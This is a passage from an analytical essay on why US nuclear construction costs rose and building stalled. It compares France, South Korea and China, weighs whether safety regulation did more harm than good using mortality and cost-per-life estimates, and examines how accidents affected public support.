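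Grubler knew how much EDF had spent on construction each year but not how much each reactor had cost, so he estimated reactor costs by using a model to divide up the spending. In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, published construction costs for pairs of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used these figures and found that costs had grown by 3.7 percent a year, whereas Grubler's estimates implied 9 percent. Over 15 years, costs would multiply by about 1.7 at the lower rate and 3.6 at the higher rate.

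Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF gained experience with a particular type of reactor, but that moving to larger reactors cancelled out the benefit. This fits Grubler's explanation, although it suggests that the industry could learn if it stuck to one design.

In their 2016 reply, Grubler and his co-authors argue that the auditors at the Cour des comptes arbitrarily left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, giving a total of €73 billion instead of €83 billion. Such an omission would make French reactors look cheaper than they were, but it would affect the rate at which costs rose only if the missing costs belonged disproportionately to the earlier or later reactors.

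Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more, which fits less well with Grubler's view of safety. But the newer reactors were larger and more complex as well as safer, and 28 observations are too few to isolate the cost of the safety features.

On any of these estimates, French costs rose substantially without a hostile regulator, but US costs rose much more. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, put the increase between the 1960s and the 2000s at about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. If the causes that doubled or tripled French costs had the same effect in the United States, causes specific to the United States would account for a further factor of three to five.

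American regulation is one of these causes, and the way the industry organised itself is another. Lovering told Reimers that nearly every American plant was a one-off, so after Three Mile Island engineers had to improvise separate solutions to the same safety problems. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, French engineers could work out a few changes and apply them at every plant of a standard design. New safety rules cost more in America partly because utilities had ordered so many different reactors.

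### Why France stopped building

France also overestimated how much electricity it would need. Grubler reports that in 1973 official planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430. By 1983 the government was cutting construction from three reactors a year to two, and possibly to one in 1985, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Glut of energy embarrasses France*. EDF exported its surplus and encouraged people to heat their homes with electricity, and builders installed electric heating in two thirds of new homes. By the end of the 1980s EDF owed about 230 billion francs.

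Low demand was only one reason French reactors ran at an average of 61 percent of capacity in 1988, a figure transhumanist_atom_understander takes as proof that the French stopped building because they weren't fully using the reactors they had. Hansard (1989), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that availability that year averaged 67.5 percent for the six reactors at Gravelines and 60 percent for the four at Dampierre. Availability measures how much of the time a plant is ready to run, whether or not anyone wants its power. EDF was also having to replace corroded steam generators in some of its older reactors.

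Even so, overcapacity explains the end of France's reactor-building boom much better than safety regulation does, since the French regulator hardly ever said no.

France nonetheless got much further than the United States before it stopped. It finished all 58 reactors in the programme, and they came to supply nearly 80 percent of its electricity. Global Chance, a group critical of French nuclear policy, complains that EDF kept building after its demand forecasts had proved wrong and didn't abandon a single order. American utilities made a similar forecasting mistake and cancelled nearly half of their reactors. So low demand doesn't have to lead to mass cancellations if the builder is a state-owned monopoly that can keep borrowing. This weakens the claim that low demand fully explains the American stall, but it is evidence for finance as a cause at least as much as for regulation.

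French costs rose again when building resumed. EDF began a reactor of a new design at Flamanville in 2007, and by 2012 it had raised its estimate from €3.3 billion to €8.5 billion. French regulators had become more assertive by then, and in 2008 they stopped work for a few weeks over the quality of concrete, welding and steel framing. A stoppage that short can't explain much of the increase. Grubler also notes a suspicion that French companies had lost critical skills in the long gap between orders, as American companies had before they started work at Vogtle.

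### South Korea and China

If the utility's figures are right, South Korea's overnight costs halved between its first reactor, begun in 1971, and its most recent ones. But they started high, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that the recent reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, were still at the high end of what reactors begun around the world in the 1970s had cost.

The Breakthrough Institute attributes South Korea's nuclear success mainly to its choice of reactors and the structure of its industry, and little to lenient safety rules. The country skipped the demonstration stage, imported large foreign reactors that already worked, and developed its own design later. A single company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds, owns and runs the plants, so it can apply what it learns on one project to the next. Most American utilities lacked that advantage.

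China is a newer and much larger example. It had 58 working reactors in 2024. In June 2026, The B1M, a media company that covers construction, counted 39 more under construction there, half of the world total, and none in the United States. Liu and colleagues found that China's construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly stable afterwards. Its reactors usually take five to six years to build.

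In the Belfer Center seminar *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Shangwei Liu described how he estimated the construction costs of Chinese nuclear plants. Independently audited figures don't exist, so he gathered total costs from news stories, industry reports, statistical yearbooks, interviews and environmental assessments. He removed the interest, assuming a rate of 3.5 percent because China's state-owned nuclear companies borrow at about 3 to 4 percent. He tried to use final costs instead of first estimates, which can make a big difference. The Taishan plant, for example, cost about 70 percent more than planned.

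China's cheap loans and quick construction also save a lot of interest. By the formula given earlier, borrowing at 3.5 percent for five and a half years adds about 10 percent to a plant's overnight cost. Borrowing at 8 percent for twelve years, as an unlucky American utility might have done, adds 68 percent. The same reactor, with the same safety equipment, would therefore have a much higher total cost in the second case.

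Liu thinks China's costs fell mainly because Chinese companies replaced foreign suppliers. Some Chinese-made parts, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones, and plants with a higher share of domestic content had lower costs. Practice helped less than one might expect. As they gained experience, construction firms got faster at putting up buildings, but installation firms got slower at fitting equipment, probably because the equipment kept changing and becoming more complex. When China built reactors in pairs, the second took about as long as the first.

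Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation. They could be right, but they compare costs with domestic content and offer no similar measure of how strict or stable the rules were. Liu (2025) says in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, that the data can't separate the effects of cheap labour, larger-scale supply chains, financing and subsidies. Another possible cause, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, is that decades of planned orders gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to invest in workers and equipment.

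China has also made its reactors safer while continuing to build them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the government decided it needed more advanced designs. The first reactors of each new type cost more and took longer to build, and Liu reports that the move to advanced designs has raised costs. But China kept approving reactors, and has approved around ten a year since 2022. Higher safety standards can evidently raise costs without stopping construction when the state provides loans, fixed electricity prices and a long list of future orders.

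In the seminar, Liu said that China's main domestic reactor design costs about $2 per watt at home and twice as much in Pakistan. He attributes the difference to the two countries' industries and policies. The designers' skill evidently wasn't enough to keep prices low abroad, so lighter safety rules alone probably wouldn't bring China's prices to the United States. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* also concedes that China's public financing, top-down planning and low construction wages are unlikely to be repeatable in the United States.

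France, South Korea and China all had a dominant or state-backed builder and a long run of planned orders, and they repeated designs more than American utilities did. They also seem to have had more predictable regulation. Because so few countries had these advantages, and had them all at once, nobody can isolate the effect of predictable regulation. The comparison still makes it hard to argue that safety rules were the only important difference, or that costs had to rise as fast as they did in America.

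### Relaxing the rules

Governments have recently begun to change the rules, which could eventually provide a more direct test. The ADVANCE Act, signed by President Biden in July 2024, required the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for the agency's reviews.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on the NRC went much further. It told the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to rewrite its regulations, and to reconsider its use of the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. As The Spectator reports, Trump's orders that month also called for more nuclear exports and stronger domestic supply chains, so the administration wasn't relying on deregulation alone.

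In late August 2026, the NRC was still preparing to drop ALARA, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The agency says the change will make the rules clearer, while Pappas warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects to the wider reforms on safety grounds.

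Dropping ALARA would be a poor test of premise 2. Researchers have traced much of the growth in American construction costs to other requirements and to problems on site. McDermott also notes that other countries have adopted the principle, so adopting it can't by itself explain why costs rose so much faster in the United States. American regulators may have applied it more strictly, but that claim would need evidence.

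Early effects of recent reforms are easier to see in licensing. The three construction permits the NRC issued for advanced reactors in 2026 suggest the agency has become more willing or able to approve new designs. But the companies still need operating licences and don't yet know what their reactors will cost.

Britain is trying something similar. In 2025 the government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of Britain's competition authority. The taskforce reported in November that regulation had become too complex and risk-averse, and that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It recommended a single commission to make final decisions where several regulators now overlap, and rules that keep the cost of safety measures in proportion to the risk they remove. The government accepted the recommendations in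 principle.

The British reforms are too recent to have produced any evidence about costs. Britain last opened a nuclear power station in 1995, and construction of the next one, Hinkley Point C, began years before the taskforce existed. Any savings from the taskforce's recommendations will come mainly in later projects.

### What would count as evidence

Premise 2 would gain support if utilities began ordering many reactors with private money soon after the rules changed, and if those reactors cost much less than comparable ones built under the old rules. It would lose support if the NRC approved reactors quickly and cheaply but companies still declined to build them, or if they built them and costs overran for the same reasons as at Vogtle. The unused combined licences of the 2010s are already weak evidence against the premise. They are not strong evidence because their holders would still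 have had to pay to comply with the rules.

A boom in reactor orders would be ambiguous evidence because the other causes of the stall are also changing. American electricity demand is growing again, partly because of AI data centres, and technology companies are investing in reactors. The federal government is offering financial help as well as lighter rules. Supporters of premise 2 would credit a recovery to deregulation, and their opponents would credit it to demand and public money.

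Lower costs could also be misleading, because better management might have caused them. To attribute the savings to the new rules, researchers would have to compare similar reactors and identify what the rules no longer required of builders, such as inspections, paperwork or extra steel. They would also have to check whether crews had become better at the job.

It is too early to judge the effect on costs. A reactor that received its construction permit in 2026 would probably not open until the 2030s, even if it were built as quickly as a Chinese one. The eight large reactors in the Commerce Department's agreement may eventually offer the best comparison. Six would use the same Westinghouse design as Vogtle, and two a South Korean design. If American crews could build the South Korean reactors at close to South Korean prices under the new rules, the case for premise 2 would be much stronger.

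## Whether nuclear safety rules did more harm than good

Premise 3 depends on how the accidents that the rules prevented compare with the deaths and emissions from fossil fuels that utilities burned instead of using nuclear power. Researchers have studied the harm from fossil fuels in detail, though mostly by looking at reactors that ran or that governments closed, rather than reactors that were never built. They know much less about the accidents that the rules prevented.

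### Expensive rules and excessive rules

A rule can make reactors more expensive without being excessive. Suppose a backup pump costs $10 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 100,000. It prevents $1 million of expected damage a year, or $40 million over 40 years, so it is well worth buying. But if the regulator requires the same pump when a $5 billion plant is nearly finished, and installing it delays opening by a year, the delay adds $400 million in interest at 8 percent. The pump then costs about ten times as much as the damage it prevents.

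A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording explains that pollution and safety risks are costs that a product's price should include. A reactor without a safety pump would look cheaper only because its neighbours bore part of the cost. Coal power also looks cheaper than it is when a plant's owner doesn't pay for the deaths its smoke causes. If regulators make reactor owners pay to reduce their risks but demand much less of coal plants, utilities will choose coal too often, even if every nuclear rule is sensible on its own.

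### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) uses death rates from European data that cover every stage from mining to waste disposal.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Range | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent per gigawatt-hour |
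|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coal | 28.7 | 7.2–114 | 1,045 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7–11.2 | 602 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | not given | 65 |

A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 80 percent of capacity produces about seven terawatt-hours a year. At the central death rates, coal plants producing the same amount would kill about 200 people a year, gas plants about 20, and the reactor one person every two years.

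Even that nuclear death rate may be too high, because it relies on the linear no-threshold model. Kharecha and Hansen note that by 2006 a United Nations scientific committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl. Deaths from coal smoke are also estimated statistically, since doctors can't trace individual deaths to a particular source. But epidemiologists have measured higher death rates at ordinary levels of air pollution, whereas the doses most people get from reactors are too low to have a detectable effect.

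Kharecha and Hansen then estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had supplied all the electricity that the world's reactors generated from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that coal would have replaced each reactor that ran at more than 65 percent of capacity and that gas would have replaced the others, so coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the electricity. On that assumption, nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. It also avoided 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. The death rate for coal, and therefore the number of deaths prevented, could be as low as a quarter of their estimate or as high as four times it.

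In *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen answered a critique by Benjamin Sovacool and others, denying that they had singled out the worst estimates for coal or treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Their choice of coal as the replacement for nuclear power matters a great deal, because their estimate would be about ten times smaller if gas had replaced all the reactors. They defend this choice on the grounds that utilities built most reactors before 1990, when gas plants suited to running around the clock weren't yet available. That argument applies well to the American reactors cancelled in the 1970s and early 1980s, at least for what would have been their first decade of operation.

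The estimate of 1.84 million deaths prevented measures the benefit of reactors that regulators allowed to run, not the harm that regulation did, so a defender of the rules could cite it as easily as a critic. The death rates are more useful for testing premise 3, because they indicate how much harm resulted from each missing reactor.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, tried to directly estimate the harm from reactors that were never built. They calculated that without the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants would have come to supply about 94 percent of American electricity, preventing 2.3 million early deaths by 2020. They had to assume many more reactors, each about three times as powerful as the real ones. That is hard to believe, because the industry had stopped receiving orders before the accident and its customers already had too much capacity.

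### What happened when governments closed reactors

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and two more by the end of 2017. It closed them for political rather than economic reasons, which makes the effects easier to isolate. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

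They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gives more detail. Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear output a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, or 21 per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear output, not far below Kharecha and Hansen's rate for coal.

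This version put the total cost higher, at $12.2 billion a year, but the result depended heavily on the method. Valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million cut the total to $6.4 billion. Using readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions reduced the cost of the deaths from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion.

Jarvis and colleagues valued the reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste from Germany's reactor closures at only $0.2 billion a year. They estimated that the closures would cost about $250 billion over 21 years and that an accident like Fukushima could cost up to $750 billion. By their calculation, the closures would break even if the chance of such an accident in Germany during that period were about one in three. They cite research that puts the chance of one somewhere in the world at 50 percent every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the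 world's reactors, so its own chance over 21 years was about 1 percent at most.

This is strong evidence against closing reactors that work well, but closing a reactor is different from making it safer. Germany had already paid to build its reactors, so by closing them it gave up cheap electricity and saved little. A safety rule usually makes a reactor more expensive but leaves it running. The $0.2 billion also measures only the risk that remained after decades of regulation, whereas *B* in the inequality for premise 3 depends on how dangerous the reactors would have been without the rules.

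Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did, without counting deaths from pollution.

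Their finding shows that a precaution can kill people in ways its supporters didn't expect. To judge whether the shutdown was a mistake, one would have to compare the cold-weather deaths with the deaths from further accidents that it might have prevented. The finding applies less well to a country that builds too few reactors, because its electricity prices don't rise suddenly as they do when a whole fleet closes at once.

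### The cost of saving a life

Other critics looked at safety spending. In *Understanding Risk*, a chapter of *The Nuclear Energy Option*, Cohen (1990) estimated that the United States was spending $2.5 billion for each life it saved by making reactors safer. He argued that the same money could save thousands of lives if spent on cancer screening or road safety. In *Nuclear Power is Too Safe*, Devanney compares this with a study of 587 life-saving measures. Measures such as vaccination cost $10 or less for each year of life saved, seat belts and smoke detectors cost $100 to $1,000, and radiation standards cost from $1 million to several billion.

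A simple calculation also gives Cohen's figure of $2.5 billion per life saved. In a later essay, Cohen cites the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated one meltdown in every 20,000 years of plant operation and about 400 deaths in the average meltdown. That is 0.02 deaths a year for each plant, or 0.8 over 40 years. If later rules added $2 billion to the cost of a plant and removed this risk entirely, they cost $2.5 billion per life saved.

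The calculation favors regulators by assuming that rules could remove the risk entirely, which no rules could do. But it unfairly attributes the whole additional $2 billion to regulation, when part of it would have come from bad management. It also leaves out harms other than deaths. When Kharecha and Hansen wrote in 2013, nobody had conclusively attributed a death to radiation from Fukushima, yet estimates of the accident's total cost run from $330 billion to $750 billion.

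The same problem affects an example in the American Nuclear Society's *Cost/Benefit Analyses of Nuclear Requirements*, an opinion piece whose author suspects that many nuclear requirements cost billions of dollars per life saved. The example is a proposed filter that would stop radioactive caesium from escaping certain reactors in an accident. Caesium can make land unusable for decades, so saving lives is only part of such a filter's benefit.

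Burnett (1977) measured the harm from delay in terms of health, which comes closer to testing the safety rules. He calculated that delaying a 1,000-megawatt plant by one month could cause the equivalent of 38,000 person-days of illness if oil and coal plants each supplied half of the missing electricity. That was about ten times the harm he expected from meltdowns over the plant's 40-year life. If safety rules caused ten of the roughly 60 months added to construction times, that delay did about a hundred times as much harm to health as all the meltdowns he expected.

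Burnett also took his estimate of meltdown risk from the 1975 study. His conclusion would hold even if that estimate were considerably too low, because a risk ten times higher would still justify only a month's delay. But he counted only harm to health, leaving out the loss of land and property.

### Accidents that didn't happen

The 1975 study probably underestimated the chance of a meltdown. American reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the true rate had been one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one so soon would have been about 2.5 percent. But the study seems to have overestimated the consequences. Federal regulators found that the accident caused no injuries or health effects among workers or neighbours, whereas the study estimated that a meltdown would cause 400 deaths on average. These errors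 partly cancel out in Cohen's estimate of deaths.

American reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. This suggests that the safety upgrades made after the accident worked, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10 percent chance of coming in the first tenth of the industry's operating history. Cohen doesn't estimate how much the later requirements reduced the risk of core damage.

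Plants also became more reliable, going from about 60 percent of their theoretical maximum output in 1985 to 90 percent by 2000, according to Poberejsky and Gex. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the difference is 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, enough to prevent about 75 deaths if it replaces coal. Safety rules may explain some of the improvement, since good maintenance prevents both accidents and breakdowns. But operators were also gaining experience and facing more competition, so the improvement shows at most that strict rules didn't stop existing plants from running well.

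A good safety record can't show that the rules were unnecessary, because one would expect the same record if the rules were very effective. The tsunami of March 2011 hit two Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa, with waves of up to about 14 metres. Fukushima Daiichi had a 5.7-metre sea wall, and the water flooded its backup generators. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall. It shut down safely, and local people used it as a refuge. The day before the tsunami, a critic could have cited both plants' safety records as evidence that Onagawa's extra nine metres of wall were a waste of money.

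Hindsight can also make a reasonable precaution look foolish. Tests in 1970 and 1971 raised doubts about emergency cooling, and regulators responded with a research programme that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cohen reports that by 1979 improved tests had shown that the cooling systems worked even better than engineers had expected. The alarm was therefore mistaken, but nobody could have known that without the research. Utilities were ordering dozens of reactors whose safety depended on emergency cooling, so the money was probably well spent.

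### A rough comparison

Suppose utilities had finished 40 more 1,000-megawatt reactors under lighter rules, about a third of the number they cancelled. If each had run for 30 years at 80 percent of capacity, together they would have generated about 8,400 terawatt-hours. The table shows the additional harm from using coal or gas instead, based on Kharecha and Hansen's rates and the values Jarvis and colleagues used, $7.9 million per death and $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

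| | Coal instead | Gas instead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths | 240,000 | 24,000 |
| Greenhouse gases (billion tonnes) | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Total value of the harm | $2.3 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Number of Fukushimas with the same cost | 3 to 7 | 0.6 to 1.3 |

If coal plants replaced the 40 reactors, the rules were worth having only if they prevented at least three accidents as costly as Fukushima. If gas plants replaced them, preventing one might have been enough. The real figure is probably in between, because utilities in the 1980s mostly planned coal plants and later turned to gas.

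The death rate for coal makes nearly as much difference. Cohen, who strongly supported nuclear power, estimated that air pollution from a coal plant causes about 25 deaths a year, an eighth of the rate in the table. At that rate, the rules would be worth having if they prevented one or two Fukushimas, even if coal replaced all the missing reactors.

It is hard to say whether the rules prevented that many. At the worldwide accident rate that Jarvis and colleagues cite, American reactors would have had a 5 to 12 percent chance of a Fukushima-scale accident in their roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation. If the risk would have been ten times as high without the rules, they prevented about one such accident. To prevent three, they would have had to cut the risk more than twentyfold.

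The number of extra reactors that lighter rules would have produced is a guess. If it were only ten, preventing one or two accidents like Fukushima would justify the rules, even at the higher death rate for coal. The calculation also leaves out the cost of compliance at the plants utilities did build, which counts against the rules.

Premise 3 is therefore plausible for American nuclear rules as a whole, but nobody has established it. It is most likely true if the rules stopped dozens of reactors and coal took their place. Critics have a better case if they compare the actual rules with cheaper ones that would have prevented almost as many accidents, but that comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that safety rules can go wrong.

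### Relaxing nuclear rules to power AI

The demand for electricity from AI data centres has given governments a new reason to relax nuclear rules. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue against this in *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute. Reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, and they think this can't safely be sped up to match the pace of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which draws on their report, adds that officials are using a race with China to justify abandoning safety thresholds that were kept throughout the Cold War. It also objects that the benefits of AI, which are supposed to make the additional risk worthwhile, are unproven.

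The best reply is that a reactor safety rule that does more harm than good is a bad rule no matter who buys the electricity. If AI companies will use the electricity anyway, the alternative to a reactor may be a gas plant, which kills more people for the same output. A threshold's age also isn't evidence that anyone properly weighed its drawbacks. The AEC's 1971 limits on radioactive releases, for example, were partly an attempt to reassure the public.

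This reply justifies dropping rules that do more harm than good, but not dropping them quickly. Guerra and Khlaaf make a good point that if a new reactor takes ten years, relaxing the rules now won't do much for the data centres that companies are building today. AI's demand for power is therefore a poor reason to hurry a review, and regulators in a hurry are more likely to discard useful rules along with wasteful ones.

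### Which rules look excessive

Strict safety standards don't always make an industry more expensive. The blog post *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017) argues that nuclear power could have become safer and cheaper, and uses aviation as an example. Between 1960 and 2013, American air travel grew 19-fold, deaths per passenger-mile fell by a factor of about 1,000, and flying became cheaper. But governments regulated aircraft safety closely throughout, so the example supports improving safety rules rather than removing them. Airlines also had many more accidents to learn from than reactor operators did.

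Some nuclear rules may even have made plants less safe. Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) gives the example of snubbers, the shock-absorbing pipe supports that builders added to meet earthquake rules. An NRC inspector told them that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers". Snubbers can fail, and they get in the way of inspections. They also make pipes more rigid, and so less able to cope with the heating and cooling from reactor startups and shutdowns, which are far more frequent than earthquakes. In cramped older plants, the additional supports also made maintenance take longer, which exposed workers to more radiation.

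Nichols and Wildavsky found similar problems with repairs and tests. The rules required builders to redo welds with even tiny holes, and redoing a weld could weaken the pipe. Frequent testing could wear out the diesel generators that a plant would need in an emergency. At the second St. Lucie reactor, NRC staff decided against one such test for this reason, though Nichols and Wildavsky thought the agency seldom made that choice.

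They blame the NRC's habit of specifying each part and procedure in detail instead of setting a standard for the safety of the whole plant. Early regulators took this approach because they had no practical way to calculate a plant's overall safety. But nobody could check so many details. An official who had inspected two construction sites with 7,500 workers between them said he couldn't have looked at even 1 percent of the work.

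Rules that required more equipment without making the plant safer look most clearly excessive. Changes that delayed a nearly finished plant to remove a small risk also look excessive, because the delay itself did so much harm. So do requirements to reduce routine releases that were already tiny, unless the reductions were very cheap. Even under the linear no-threshold model, such small releases would cause little harm.

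Requirements for emergency cooling, strong containment buildings, backup power and flood protection look much easier to justify. Accidents can cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so these measures can be worth a great deal even if they make accidents only slightly less likely. How a plant meets a requirement still matters. After Three Mile Island, regulators wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority's new Sequoyah plant to be able to handle a build-up of hydrogen. Filling the containment building with nitrogen would have prevented a fire, but workers would have needed breathing equipment to go inside. The utility chose igniters that would burn off the hydrogen before much could collect.

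The costs and benefits of routine regulation are closer to even. The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) estimates that regulation costs each plant $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year, mostly for paperwork. At the worldwide accident rate used above, the expected cost of a Fukushima-scale accident is about $3 million to $20 million a year per reactor. Oversight on this scale could pay for itself if accidents would be two or three times as likely without it. It also costs a large reactor only about $1 to $2 per megawatt-hour, which is too little to explain why utilities stopped building.

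## Accidents and lost trust as the cause of the stall

Some people who agree that the nuclear stall did great harm blame accidents rather than regulation. They argue that a few bad accidents destroyed public support, which led politicians and utilities to give up on reactors, and that stronger safety measures early on would have prevented the accidents and protected the industry. On this view, the nuclear comparison supports AI safety rules as a way to prevent a similar stall.

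This reading is right only if accidents reduced public support, the loss of support stopped construction, and the industry could have afforded measures that would have prevented the accidents. There is decent evidence that support fell, but it is much less clear that this is why American utilities stopped building.

### Three accidents

In March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor had entered service only 12 weeks earlier, according to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. Federal regulators found no injuries, but they responded with more rules and stricter enforcement. The undamaged reactor next to it didn't restart until 1985. According to Physics Today, it then supplied more than 800,000 homes and closed in 2019.

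The Chernobyl accident of April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. Explosions destroyed the reactor building during a safety exercise, and the open core released radioactive material for about nine days. Caesium contamination forced people to leave an area of 3,110 square kilometres, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. More than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and clean-up, which cost an estimated $68 billion. In 1991, neighbouring Belarus was still spending 22 percent of its national budget on the consequences of the accident.

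According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Soviet authorities knew about a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl reactor's design but kept it from the public and even from the operators, who then did exactly the wrong thing. After the accident, engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, and governments promised to notify each other of accidents that could affect them. A 1987 referendum led Italy to phase out nuclear power.

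A tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011, and several reactors melted down. Japan halted its plans for new reactors, and Germany began closing all 17 of its existing ones. Researchers have linked both countries' shutdowns to additional deaths. Chernobyl and Fukushima rate a 7 on the international seven-point scale for nuclear accidents, and Three Mile Island rates a 5.

### What happened to public support

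In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported the expansion of nuclear power, and by 1984 nearly two thirds opposed it, according to an article in Just Security. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island could explain this shift, but the figures are more than ten years apart, and electricity bills, cost overruns and protests could have changed many minds before the accident.

Opinion data on Chernobyl are scarce but more informative. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish surveys from just before and after the accident, in which the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent and the negative share rose from 32 to 44 percent. The paper also cites Gallup polls in which American support fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016. Fukushima probably explains some of that drop,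 but other causes could also have contributed over those six years.

### Chernobyl and the number of reactors

Makarin and his co-authors also tested whether Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power. They counted how many reactors each country gained or lost every year, for all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, and compared the years before and after the accident within each country. The table shows the estimated change in a country's net gain of reactors per year.

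| Countries | Simple comparison | Adjusted for GDP per person | Adjusted for each country's long-run trend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

By the simple comparison, the 15 democracies together gained about ten fewer reactors per year after Chernobyl. Every estimate except the +0.01 is statistically significant.

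Even so, the study probably overstates the accident's effect. Chernobyl affected every country at once, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed in the mid-1980s could be mistaken for an effect of the accident. The study also counts working reactors rather than orders. If the accident deterred a utility from ordering a reactor in 1986, the count would not have reflected that until the 1990s, because reactors take so long to build.

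Yet Makarin and colleagues found that growth fell immediately after Chernobyl. Delays to plants already under construction could explain this, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the slowdown to longer delays in democracies. But decisions made years before the accident could also explain it. American utilities had ordered their last reactor in 1978, and France had cut back its programme by 1983. These two countries had 133 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985, so growth would have slowed around then even without Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues write that the American fleet stopped growing after the accident, but by the official count it grew until 1990.

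Italy is a clearer case because its voters acted directly and soon after the accident. Ukraine, by contrast, suffered some of the worst damage but later got more than half of its electricity from reactors. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. Worldwide nuclear capacity also kept rising, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026). Even a very bad accident therefore doesn't necessarily end construction, and what happens afterward depends a lot on a country's politics and its other sources of energy.

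The fossil fuel industry was one political influence. Makarin and colleagues matched its campaign donations to more than 37,000 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members voted for nuclear power less often when they received more of this money, which had not been true before the accident. The change was greatest in close votes and on the bills that mattered most to the industry. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other questions of public safety.

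Donors may have given more to politicians who were already turning against reactors, so the votes don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Still, the pattern suggests the accident gave nuclear power's competitors an opportunity. A safer industry would have given them fewer opportunities, but they would still have had a reason to oppose it.

### The timing in the United States

The lost-trust explanation is weakest for the American stall. Orders collapsed in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused that collapse. At least 52 of the 124 cancellations also came before the accident, and Koomey adds that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Poberejsky and Gex nevertheless conclude that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet.

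Utilities had already postponed 70 reactors by September 1974, when they had far more capacity than they needed. Koomey and Hultman mention two events that could point to an early loss of trust, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the departure of three General Electric engineers to join anti-nuclear organisations, but both came after these postponements.

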